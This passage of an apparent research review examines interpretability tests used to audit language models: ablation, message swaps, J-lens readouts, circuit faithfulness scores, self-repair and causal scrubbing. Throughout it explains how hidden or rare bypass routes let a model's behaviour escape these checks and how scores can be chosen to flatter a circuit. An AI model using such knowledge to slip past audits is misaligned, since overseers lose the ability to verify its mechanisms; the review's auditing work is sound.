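The reference could also expose a bypass, because a model that scored clearly above it with the broadcast off must have received the missing facts some other way. Nobody can calculate such a ceiling for the J-space, because nobody knows what the rest of the activation contains.

The method of ablation also matters. On four further models, trained on less data, He and Wu compared three replacements for the broadcast: zeros, an average broadcast for the same kind of question, and the broadcast from a random other input. With each replacement, the models answered between 108 and 140 of 512 composition questions correctly, far below the references of 238 and 271. On local questions, zeros and averages changed the score by at most 17 questions in either direction, but the broadcast from another input lowered it by up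 to 76, evidently because it interfered with modules that didn't need a broadcast. An auditor using only that method could have wrongly concluded that local questions depend on the workspace.

On the second rung, He and Wu replace the message instead of removing it. Suppose that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They take the message that the holder module wrote for the second input and insert it into the first. There are three possible outcomes:

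- "Room" means that the location module ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message contained a finished answer, which the location module passed on.
- "Hospital" means that the message named Bill and the location module looked him up in its own memory.

The main models gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% when nobody had touched the message.

The usual version of this experiment can't distinguish a model that passes on a finished answer from one that looks it up, because both give the same answer. He and Wu demonstrate this with two models that differ only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question, and both failed without the broadcast. A standard replacement changed both models' answers to the second input's answer in all 512 cases. In a test with three distinct outcomes, one model passed on a finished answer every time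 and the other looked it up every time. He and Wu produced the first model by scrambling the location module's own facts during training. They trained four more models with those facts scrambled in only a quarter of the composition examples, and these also mostly passed on finished answers.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache suggest a test for Claude, based on the local-global test from neuroscience, in which rival routes also lead to different predictions. In the original test, a participant learns that a sequence such as AAAAB is the normal pattern. After four As, the immediate transitions favour another A, while the pattern as a whole favours B. In humans, the prediction based on immediate transitions survives even in sleep and coma, while the one based on the whole pattern appears to require consciousness. If suppressing the J-space made Claude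 expect A where it had expected B, the prediction of A would have come by a route that bypassed the suppressed contents.

The remaining rungs concern how the message acts. When He and Wu left the foreign message in place but restored the location module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing only the altered queries reproduced the foreign message's effect just as often. The fourth rung used a variant in which one message reaches three modules with different facts. In 84% of episodes, all three modules answered correctly by combining the message with their own facts.

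He and Wu also trained a workspace model in which one module could read all the facts. The model had specialised modules, competition for a limited workspace and a broadcast to every module, and it answered every test question. But replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 outputs, which shows that the model bypassed its workspace.

The case is harder when the model uses both routes. He and Wu connected the two memory modules directly and switched the broadcast off in half the training examples. When they zeroed the broadcast, the two resulting models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512. Substituting a borrowed broadcast made them lose 96 and 84. Replacing one message moved 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. So the models were using the broadcast much more than the loss after zeroing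 it suggested.

These message tests show that a channel is in use, but not that it is the only one. Restoring the queries undid the effect of messages sent by either route, because both ended in the same memory lookup. A mechanism could pass the second and third rungs almost perfectly even if the exclusivity premise were false.

The protocol has so far been applied to one ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that model, He and Wu tested the representation of a name that the model had written and later had to look up in a table. They did not test the J-space. Replacing the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. With the representation disabled at every layer, the model still got 69 answers correct, down from 100, so it had other ways to find the name. Applying the tests to the J-space would require identifying which components read a given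 concept.

### Rebuilding what an ablation removes

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran eleven kinds of workspace experiment on Qwen3.6-27B and on two looped models, which send their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a block of four layers, sixteen times in these experiments.

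| Test | Anthropic's models | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped-in concept reaches the top five reported | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swapping the intermediate redirects a two-hop answer | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| The same swap redirects answers to varied questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Words held in mind, as read by the lens | about 25 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Qwen's results on the swaps are close to Anthropic's. But its 52% on two-hop questions doesn't settle Nanda's doubt, because a linear link between the facts could produce the same number.

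Several of the low scores have causes other than a missing workspace. Huginn answers only 28% of the two-hop questions correctly without any intervention, so a swap has few correct answers to redirect. The word counts seem to depend on the lens. A different way of extracting words from the same activations roughly doubled the count for each looped model and nearly tripled it for Qwen. Wang and Reid argue that the lens cannot detect any content that isn't currently influencing the output. That seems too strong, because the lens averages influence over many texts and would still detect an idle concept if the model stored it along the concept's usual direction, though it would miss one stored differently.

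Ouro's results show how a narrow ablation can mislead. Wang and Reid removed the direction of one relevant concept during the second loop, and all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct, which on its own suggests that the concept played no part at that stage. But when they removed the ten lens directions that best reconstructed the activation at each position, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct.

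The later loops had apparently rebuilt the single missing concept from what remained. When swaps in the second loop failed, the swapped-in answer had risen to a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. Swapping in the second loop alone redirected 21% of answers, compared with 38% when Wang and Reid kept the swap in place through all the remaining loops. Swapping only in the fourth loop redirected 25%. There, the other swaps failed because the original answer was already settled, not because later loops rebuilt the concept, since none remained.

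As a control, Wang and Reid removed ten directions belonging to random words, which left 87 to 97% of answers intact across the three models. This rules out that losing any ten directions would do the damage. However, the control may have removed less of the activation, because the ten directions removed in the main test had been chosen for fitting it well. On Qwen, which doesn't loop, 64% of answers survived the removal of those better-fitting directions, compared with 97% under the control.

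### Concepts without roles

A monitor may detect every relevant concept and still miss who is deceiving whom, because a model's plan to trick its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to trick the model. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space records who does what to whom, using sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. They ran the tests on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, which is trained to follow instructions.

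They trained probes to tell, from the activation at the end of a sentence, whether a given person was the agent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Activation without its J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

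A probe can use far more information from an activation of several thousand dimensions than from a component built from 16 lens directions, so a poor score for the J-space could just reflect its size. To make the comparison fair, Dawlah and colleagues projected the activation onto 16 random directions, and even these held slightly more information about roles than the J-space did.

When the researchers trained the probe on some pairs and tested it on another, accuracy on the whole activation fell to 28%, below chance. The probe had learned something that depended on the particular words, so the high scores in the first row don't establish that the models have one general code for "agent".

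Ablation results varied by model. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at one layer and compared the damage to performance on role questions with the damage on simple recall questions. Qwen and Gemma-3-12B showed no damage specific to roles. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the person's name cut accuracy on role questions from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect specific to roles. Three versions of the lens gave similar results. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence, where the probes had found little, had no effect.

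So the J-space does matter for roles on one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, at a position the table above does not cover. The researchers take this success as proof that their null results on the other two models are real. It shows that the method can detect an effect in Gemma, but the same procedure may be less sensitive on the other models, and later layers may recover the information from other words after a single-layer ablation. The steering experiments are even weaker evidence. Pushing activations along a "role" direction affected role assignment no more than the controls did, but a separate check that the edits were strong enough failed on all three models.

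### Carrying a claim to another model

An auditor applying a finding about Claude to another model needs tasks of the right difficulty. If the new model can't do the task, a failed swap is not evidence about its mechanisms, and this may be what happened with Qwen on poetry and arithmetic. If the task is too easy, the model may answer by a shortcut and the swap may still succeed. Useful tasks are those that the model solves unaided and on which swapping the intermediate has a distinguishable effect from swapping the answer.

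The lens also needs fresh validation. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the older logit lens predicted the model's next token better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is minor evidence, since next-token prediction isn't the J-lens's main purpose and these are small, old models. In one of the checks, a stripped-down J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers, but inspecting the words showed that it ranked the same few commas and other common tokens first for every prompt. Comparing lenses is now fairly easy because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* supplies matched pairs for eight models, in which the second lens uses a modified calculation of influence.

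The right place to intervene also varies. A swap in Ouro has to continue through every remaining loop, while in Huginn it is enough to intervene in the last few layers before the output. Someone who used one model's procedure on the other could mistake a badly placed intervention for a bypass.

Results can differ even between versions of the same model. Wang and Reid repeated their experiments on a version of Ouro with further training in reasoning, and most results barely changed. But the original had shown the language of a passage more often when the task required it, and the retrained version did not. He and Wu's scrambled training data had a larger effect, moving the computation into another module without changing the accuracy or ablation results. A readout's sensitivity on one model, or before further training, is therefore only a guess at its sensitivity on another model or after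 that training.

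## Removing components and isolating circuits

Most of the workspace experiments changed the information a mechanism carried and observed the effect on the model's answer. Researchers who study circuits rely more on two blunter tests. The removal test, used to call a circuit "necessary", ablates only the circuit, and the isolation test, used to call it "sufficient", ablates everything else.

A circuit that passes the isolation test can produce the behaviour, but other parts of the model may be able to produce it too. Only the removal test checks for these bypasses. If the behaviour remains after the circuit is removed, another part of the model must be producing it.

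### Two routes to one answer

Suppose a model has two separate routes, A and B, and gives the correct answer if at least one of them works.

| Routes left running | Correct answer? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

When either of two parallel routes can produce the answer, as in the case described earlier, removing one alone changes nothing. Someone who isolates route A will find that it gives the correct answer unaided, and may conclude that A is the mechanism. Only removing both at once shows that the model depends on the pair. If the model needed both routes, removing either would prevent the correct answer, and neither would produce it in isolation.

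The obvious remedy is to test joint removals, but there are too many to test them all. A model with n components has n single removals, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 possible removals in all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small give 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. In the model's best-known circuit, the three main output heads and their backups total eleven, and there are about nine million billion ways to choose eleven heads from 144, far too many to find that set by trying each one.

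### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found those heads while working out how GPT-2 small handles the task described earlier, in which John gives somebody a drink and the model has to name the recipient, Mary (the indirect object). They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

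They traced the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they took a head's contribution along certain paths and replaced it with its value from a sentence containing three different names, where no name repeats. The replacements that hurt most pointed to the next heads to study. This led to a circuit of 26 heads, most of which carry out three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and record the position of its first appearance.
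2. Four heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model's predictions from being too confident, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training.

When they ablated a head, they replaced its output with its average over the three-name sentences, because later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. For example, a component might respond only when its input exceeds 5, and normally receive a steady 4 from an unrelated head. Setting that head to zero would stop the component from responding, even though the head carried no information about names. Using the average keeps the steady 4 and removes only what varies from sentence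 to sentence.

The researchers found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers together and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Of the eight backups, four had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while others had copied both names equally or favoured the wrong one.

The circuit could evidently reorganise itself under testing, so a single score for the intact circuit was not enough, and Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is the average when only circuit C is running. C \ K is C with the set of components K removed.

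- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K inside C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Faithfulness tests the circuit in isolation. Completeness combines isolation with removal, by removing the same set of components, K, from both the circuit and the model and checking that they still match. In the two-route example, route A alone is perfectly faithful. But if K is the whole of A, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly through B, which shows that the circuit is missing a route. Minimality tests for unnecessary components, since a circuit that included the entire model would be faithful and complete. It allows for redundancy by checking whether a component matters after some others have been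 removed. For example, a component of route A matters once B is removed.

The 26-head circuit missed the model's score by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the performance. A cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and the two opposing heads missed by only about 0.1, so ranking the circuits by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete one.

Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K, the set of heads to remove. Random subsets and whole classes of heads both gave small mismatches, which on their own would have suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found sets with mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious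 interpretation.

The isolation test also did not fully isolate the circuit, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task, so the "circuit alone" included a good deal of unexplained computation.

Still, the account led to a useful prediction. If the model picks the name that doesn't repeat, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

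### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages spare capacity. But dropout does not explain the behaviour in every model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout.

Researchers gave a model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks for Honus Wagner's sport, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers can react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt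 later computation that depends on it.

Later layers compensated for the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer was contributing 1 point to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.3 points, so ranking layers by ablation damage would badly understate its role. The compensation grew with the loss, and the relationship was closest to linear at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

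Ablating a whole layer of factual recall is a drastic intervention on a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 and its ablation costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. They found it in later layers across several families and sizes of model. It was usually incomplete, and for a single head it varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the model did better on a token after losing the head.

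Some of the repair required no backup component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final activation by a factor S that is proportional to the activation's length. A head that strongly supports the right answer usually points the same way as much of the rest of the activation, so removing it makes the activation shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

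Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head was adding 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The formula gives a change of 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.31. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling offsets almost 40% of the drop even though no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Much of the rest came from small groups of MLP neurons that had been erasing the head's output and erased less once the head was removed.

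Auditors can rule out the rescaling as an explanation by holding S fixed during the ablation. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this for the indirect-object circuit, the known backup heads became easier to distinguish from the other heads, so the rescaling had not created the backup heads.

More recent work has found components opposing each other in undamaged models, where ablation could not have caused the opposition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The opposition was absent early in training and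 grew stronger as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, deleting the first layer also eliminates the need for that correction, so the deletion will do less damage than the layer's output would suggest, even if the model has no redundancy. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, though, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families that lack this pattern.

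The counterweights described earlier, which Ahmad and colleagues found opposing a core signal, often sit several layers after it, so they are probably a separate phenomenon with a similar effect on ablations. The same work offers a possible reason why measurements of self-repair are so noisy. Researchers who "delete" a component are choosing a dose without knowing it. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

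where v is the value they insert, m is the midpoint between the component's values on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ is its value on the opposite minus its value on the statement itself. Suppose a neuron takes the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. The neutral value is 5. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −5, far beyond the −1 that would make it look false. It gives the false statement a dose of +5, which strengthens the original signal fivefold. The same deletion has pushed both statements towards "false". Inserting an average does better, but only on average across pairs, since a pair with a small Δ can still receive a large dose.

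Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one. The newer account explains its own data well, though those data come mainly from true-or-false verdicts read at one token. The two papers also disagree about how much self-repair is explained by rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the repair they audited, while Rushing and Nanda had estimated 30%. Both figures could be right, because Ahmad and colleagues altered single neurons by controlled amounts and Rushing and Nanda replaced whole heads.

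Removal tests have to allow for the repair, whatever produces it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does so with relatively little compute. It ranks heads by how much each one's effect grows once the main heads are gone. For the 141 heads left after removing the three name movers, this takes 284 evaluations instead of an astronomical number. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which is the pattern shown in the two-route table.

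The method works only if the researcher knows which components to remove first. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to removing the three name movers, the ranking placed a known backup above another head only about 40% of the time, worse than chance. The method's scores also agreed with independent measurements of repair in 11 of 12 other tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The two-route problem can also recur among the backups. If either of two backups can replace the main heads on its own, removing just one of them still changes nothing.

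### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

Faithfulness is an average over test sentences, and GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of the indirect-object sentences wrong. A circuit could therefore reproduce none of those errors and still score very well. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked for this by scoring agreement separately on the sentences the model gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested the original hand-built circuit and three found by automated methods. For the results below, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages.

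| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The task allows only two answers, so when the model is wrong and a circuit's answer differs, the circuit's answer is the correct name. The hand-built circuit performs better than the model it is supposed to explain. It captures how GPT-2 small gets the right answer but omits whatever causes its errors.

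To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back. Their final extension restored 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. Random extensions of the same form reached at most 41% agreement on errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reached only 20%. So the added heads carried information about which sentences the model would get wrong.

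Much of that information came from the word for the object being given, which shouldn't matter. In the restored circuit, this word weakens the signal that normally steers attention away from the repeated name, so the name movers copy the wrong person. When the researchers inserted only the altered signal into the original circuit, it reproduced the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. They also replaced the information about the object with what the model would have had if the object were "a snack", which restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated this while holding the steering signal fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so most of the object's influence was travelling through that signal. They don't know why an object such as a bone misleads the model.

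A smaller group of errors began in the first layer. Five heads there change how the model represents the correct name. This change makes the name movers less likely to retrieve the name and the two opposing heads more likely to retrieve it. Inserting the change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

In both cases, the heads in the published circuit performed their usual function on altered inputs. A monitor on the name movers would have shown them copying the wrong name. But the explanation that these heads copy the name that doesn't repeat would have been false for those sentences.

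Circuits reproduce a model's errors less well than its correct answers, and on some tasks this is partly because errors are close calls, where a slight disturbance changes the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors only with correct answers that were equally close, several gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank, and at least one reversed. For the indirect-object circuits, a gap remained in every configuration. A shortage of errors during discovery doesn't fully explain the gap either. On one set of science questions the model was wrong 38% of the time, and a circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80% of its correct answers but only 54% of its errors. In the indirect-object task, giving errors half the total weight during discovery raised agreement on them from 9% to 37% and lowered agreement on correct answers from 99% to 91%.

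The result isn't universal. On a task about completing Python documentation, one circuit reproduced 69% of errors and 66% of correct answers. But the indirect-object circuit, one of the most closely studied, failed on the cases that most resemble what a safety auditor is looking for. Misbehaviour in a well-trained model is also a rare departure from its usual behaviour, so a circuit found by studying typical behaviour may omit the cause.

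### When the score favours the worse circuit

If faithfulness scores can hide such omissions, they may also lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. Much the same team examined this in Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using pairs of circuits of equal size. They judged each circuit's behaviour by how often it gave the model's own answer on held-out prompts, with activations from other prompts replacing everything outside the circuit. (On one of the tasks, they scored correct answers instead.) Call this Q. They then computed a standard faithfulness score F on a separate set of prompts:

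F = −average of KL(model's output ‖ circuit's output)

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so a higher F means a closer match. A pair of circuits is *misranked* when one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

Four automated methods produced the circuits, running up to 30 times on each of four tasks in pretrained language models. When both scores used replacement activations from other prompts, F rated the circuit with worse behaviour as better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Two other common faithfulness scores performed about as badly.

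Most of these mistakes were small. Among misranked pairs, the worse circuit trailed by an average of one or two percentage points, and with only 100 held-out prompts per task, many of the pairs were close to ties. The gaps were much larger when the researchers computed F with zeros in place of activations from other prompts. In one experiment, they made variants of a known circuit for choosing a year later than a given one. F misranked 53% of these pairs, more than random choice would have, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 26 points worse.

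Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. An isolation test leaves the circuit's components in place but replaces many of their inputs, so they compute something different than they do in the intact model. One circuit may fail because it depends on a signal from outside, such as the steady 4 in the earlier example, that the test removes. Another circuit may be a worse match in general but get a better F score because it doesn't need that signal.

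To test this explanation, the team selected 100 misranked pairs in which the behaviour differed by at least half a percentage point and the reversal appeared on two separate sets of prompts. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, covering from 80% down to 5% of the eligible groups. A repair counted only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of these, restoring 5% of the eligible groups was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

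With 50 attempts per pair, some of the repairs may be due to luck, although the second set of prompts makes that less likely. The larger selections also restore so much of the model that they hardly test an isolated circuit. The repairs at the 5% level are better evidence that a few missing inputs can determine which circuit scores higher. But Q, the standard for calling one circuit better, also comes from an isolation test with replaced inputs. The study therefore shows that two reasonable tests often disagree, partly because of the inputs they replace, but it doesn't establish which circuit is closer to the computation in the intact model.

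An auditor can learn little from a faithfulness score without knowing which replacement rule produced it. A developer could try several rules, report the most favorable score, and make a poor circuit look good without saying anything false.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check whether a set of components matters. They don't check what someone says those components compute. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests the whole explanation. It works as follows:

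1. The researchers write the explanation as a diagram that states what each part of the model computes and which parts feed into which. Anything missing from the diagram is, by implication, irrelevant.
2. They take an input and work backwards from the output. For each part in the diagram, they draw another input on which, according to the explanation, that part would compute the same thing. They do the same for the parts that feed it, with fresh draws, until they reach the start of the model.
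3. They give each supposedly irrelevant part its activation from an unrelated input.
4. They run the model on this patchwork and repeat the process over a whole dataset.

If the explanation is right, none of the substitutions should affect the model's performance. The usual measure is the share of performance that remains after them, (L_random − L_scrubbed)/(L_random − L_model), where L is the average loss and L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs.

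Wang and colleagues ran a simple version of one such substitution. They had proposed that certain heads output the position of the repeated name, whatever the name is. If so, replacing those heads' output with their output on a sentence about different people, with the repeated name in the same place, should have little effect. The replacement had less than 8% of the effect of disrupting the heads that receive the signal. Changing the position instead had at least 88% of that effect.

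Scrubbing can detect some bypasses that removal misses. If a second route is active on the test inputs and the explanation ignores it, step 3 leaves it running on the wrong input, and it may then push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas setting the route to zero would have removed its effect. However, passing is informative only if the explanation is specific, because a diagram that treats the entire model as one part passes automatically.

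The main objection is that an average score can miss a rarely used bypass. Suppose a bypass operates on one input in 100,000. In a test on 10,000 random inputs, there is about a 90% chance that it never operates. If it operates once and scrubbing ruins that answer, the average accuracy changes by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Step 3 doesn't help, because the replacement activations come from the same dataset, so they too are from inputs on which the bypass is inactive. And if the dataset consists of 15 sentence templates, a bypass that responds only to other inputs will never operate during the test. Auditors look inside a model partly because behavioural tests can miss rare failures, and an average over a narrow dataset can miss them too.

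One reply is to test on a wider distribution of inputs, ideally all of the model's training data. This would expose routes that the templates never activate, and researchers would have to specify when the mechanism applies. It is also much harder, since few explanations cover more than one narrow task, and a rare route remains rare in a larger dataset. A deployed model may also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data.

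The other reply is to look for the worst case instead of averaging, by searching for the inputs, replacement activations or joint removals that make the explanation fail most badly. The greedy search over removals in the indirect-object circuit found large failures that random sampling had missed. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work that searched over inputs and found prompts on which published circuits diverge from their models. Scoring a circuit separately on the model's errors is an easier version of the same idea, because it focuses on inputs where the model does something unusual. A search that finds no failures is reassuring only to the extent that it was thorough, and ruling out a bypass on every input would require a proof.

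### What a pass on both tests supports

Suppose a circuit produces the behaviour on its own, and the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the whole circuit. Neither route in the two-route example could give both results. Together, the results therefore support a local version of the exclusivity premise: on the inputs tested, the circuit can produce the behaviour, and no other part of the model can replace it. The three name movers in GPT-2 small don't meet this standard, because the model performs almost as well without them.

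Removing a component can also abolish a behaviour that the component doesn't itself produce. The ablation may have damaged something that a second route depends on, or pushed later layers so far from their normal state that nothing works. The result is more convincing if unrelated abilities survive and if replacing the component's output with zeros, averages or activations from other inputs leads to the same conclusion each time.

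Real circuits usually recover only part of the full model's performance, and the missing part deserves as much attention as the score. A circuit that recovers 87% of the average performance might fall slightly short on every input, or it might be perfect on most inputs and fail completely on the rest, where the model relies on another route. These two cases have very different implications for a monitor, but the average doesn't distinguish them, so auditors need results for each input, with the model's unusual behaviour scored separately.

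Perfect results on every test input only partly support a safety claim. If the auditor's prompts resemble those the model will receive, an inactive circuit is good evidence that the behaviour is absent from ordinary use. But the exclusivity premise also covers rare or adversarial inputs, and both tests could give perfect scores despite a bypass that operates only on those inputs.

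## Right answers by another route: telling an algorithm from a shortcut

Removal and isolation tests can locate the parts of a model that produce an answer. Researchers usually also want to say what those parts compute, for example that a circuit adds two numbers column by column. Correct sums alone can't establish this, because many computations give the same answers on any finite set of sums.

The image models that identified fish by the fishermen's fingers were using a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes another case, in which a small network learned where objects usually appeared instead of learning their shapes, and failed only when the objects appeared elsewhere.

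To tell an algorithm from a shortcut, researchers need to build *contrast inputs*, on which the supposed algorithm and the shortcut give different answers. This requires them to first identify a possible shortcut and work out which inputs it gets wrong.

### Column addition against a one-column shortcut

Language models write a sum from left to right, but carries travel from right to left, so the model must commit to the first digit before it has written the digits that determine the carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models of seven to eight billion parameters manage this with a shortcut. To find the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, the shortcut adds the hundreds digits and checks only the column to their right:

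- If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, it carries nothing.
- If they add up to 10 or more, it carries 1.
- If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, which the shortcut ignores, so it guesses.

In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9. The units add up to 12, and carrying raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds to 4, so the answer is 402. The shortcut would make the first digit 3 or 4 with equal probability.

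Of the 100 possible pairs of tens digits, ten add up to 9. The shortcut therefore guesses on 10% of random sums and gets half of those wrong, so it matches column addition on 95%. A second model that adds by columns but gets a random 5% of first digits wrong would have the same score on random sums.

A contrast set can tell the algorithm from the shortcut. The sums 147 + 255 and 142 + 255 differ in only one units digit, but their answers, 402 and 397, start with different digits. The shortcut ignores that units digit, so it uses the same information for both sums and can get both right only by luck.

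| How the model finds the first digit | Random sums right | Contrast sums right | Both sums of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition with random slips | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Shortcut that guesses when the tens make 9 | 95% | 50% | 25% |
| Shortcut that never carries when the tens make 9 | 95.5% | 50% | 0% |

With twenty such pairs, the column adder should get about eighteen right and the guessing shortcut about five. Thousands of random sums would not have shown the difference unless someone had separately scored those with a 9 in the tens column.

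Baeumel and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using five sets of 100 sums. Both models did well on the three sets in which the tens column alone determines the carry, and struggled with the two in which the tens digits add up to 9. One of those two sets contains sums such as 256 + 142 = 398, which involve no carrying, so carrying itself was not the difficulty. Llama-3-8B writes three digits at a time, so the team tested it on six-digit sums. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry had to pass through a 9 to reach the first group of digits.

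The models fit the shortcut a little less closely than the researchers suggest. They calculate that the shortcut should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, which is close to the models' scores of 94.6% to 98.0% on random sums. But that calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. Weighting the column sums by how often they occur gives the 95% in the table, and three of the four measured scores are above that. The models probably make some use of the units column. A probe on their activations when they wrote the first digit recovered the final units digit less than 24% of the time, which is poor, although guessing would give 10%.

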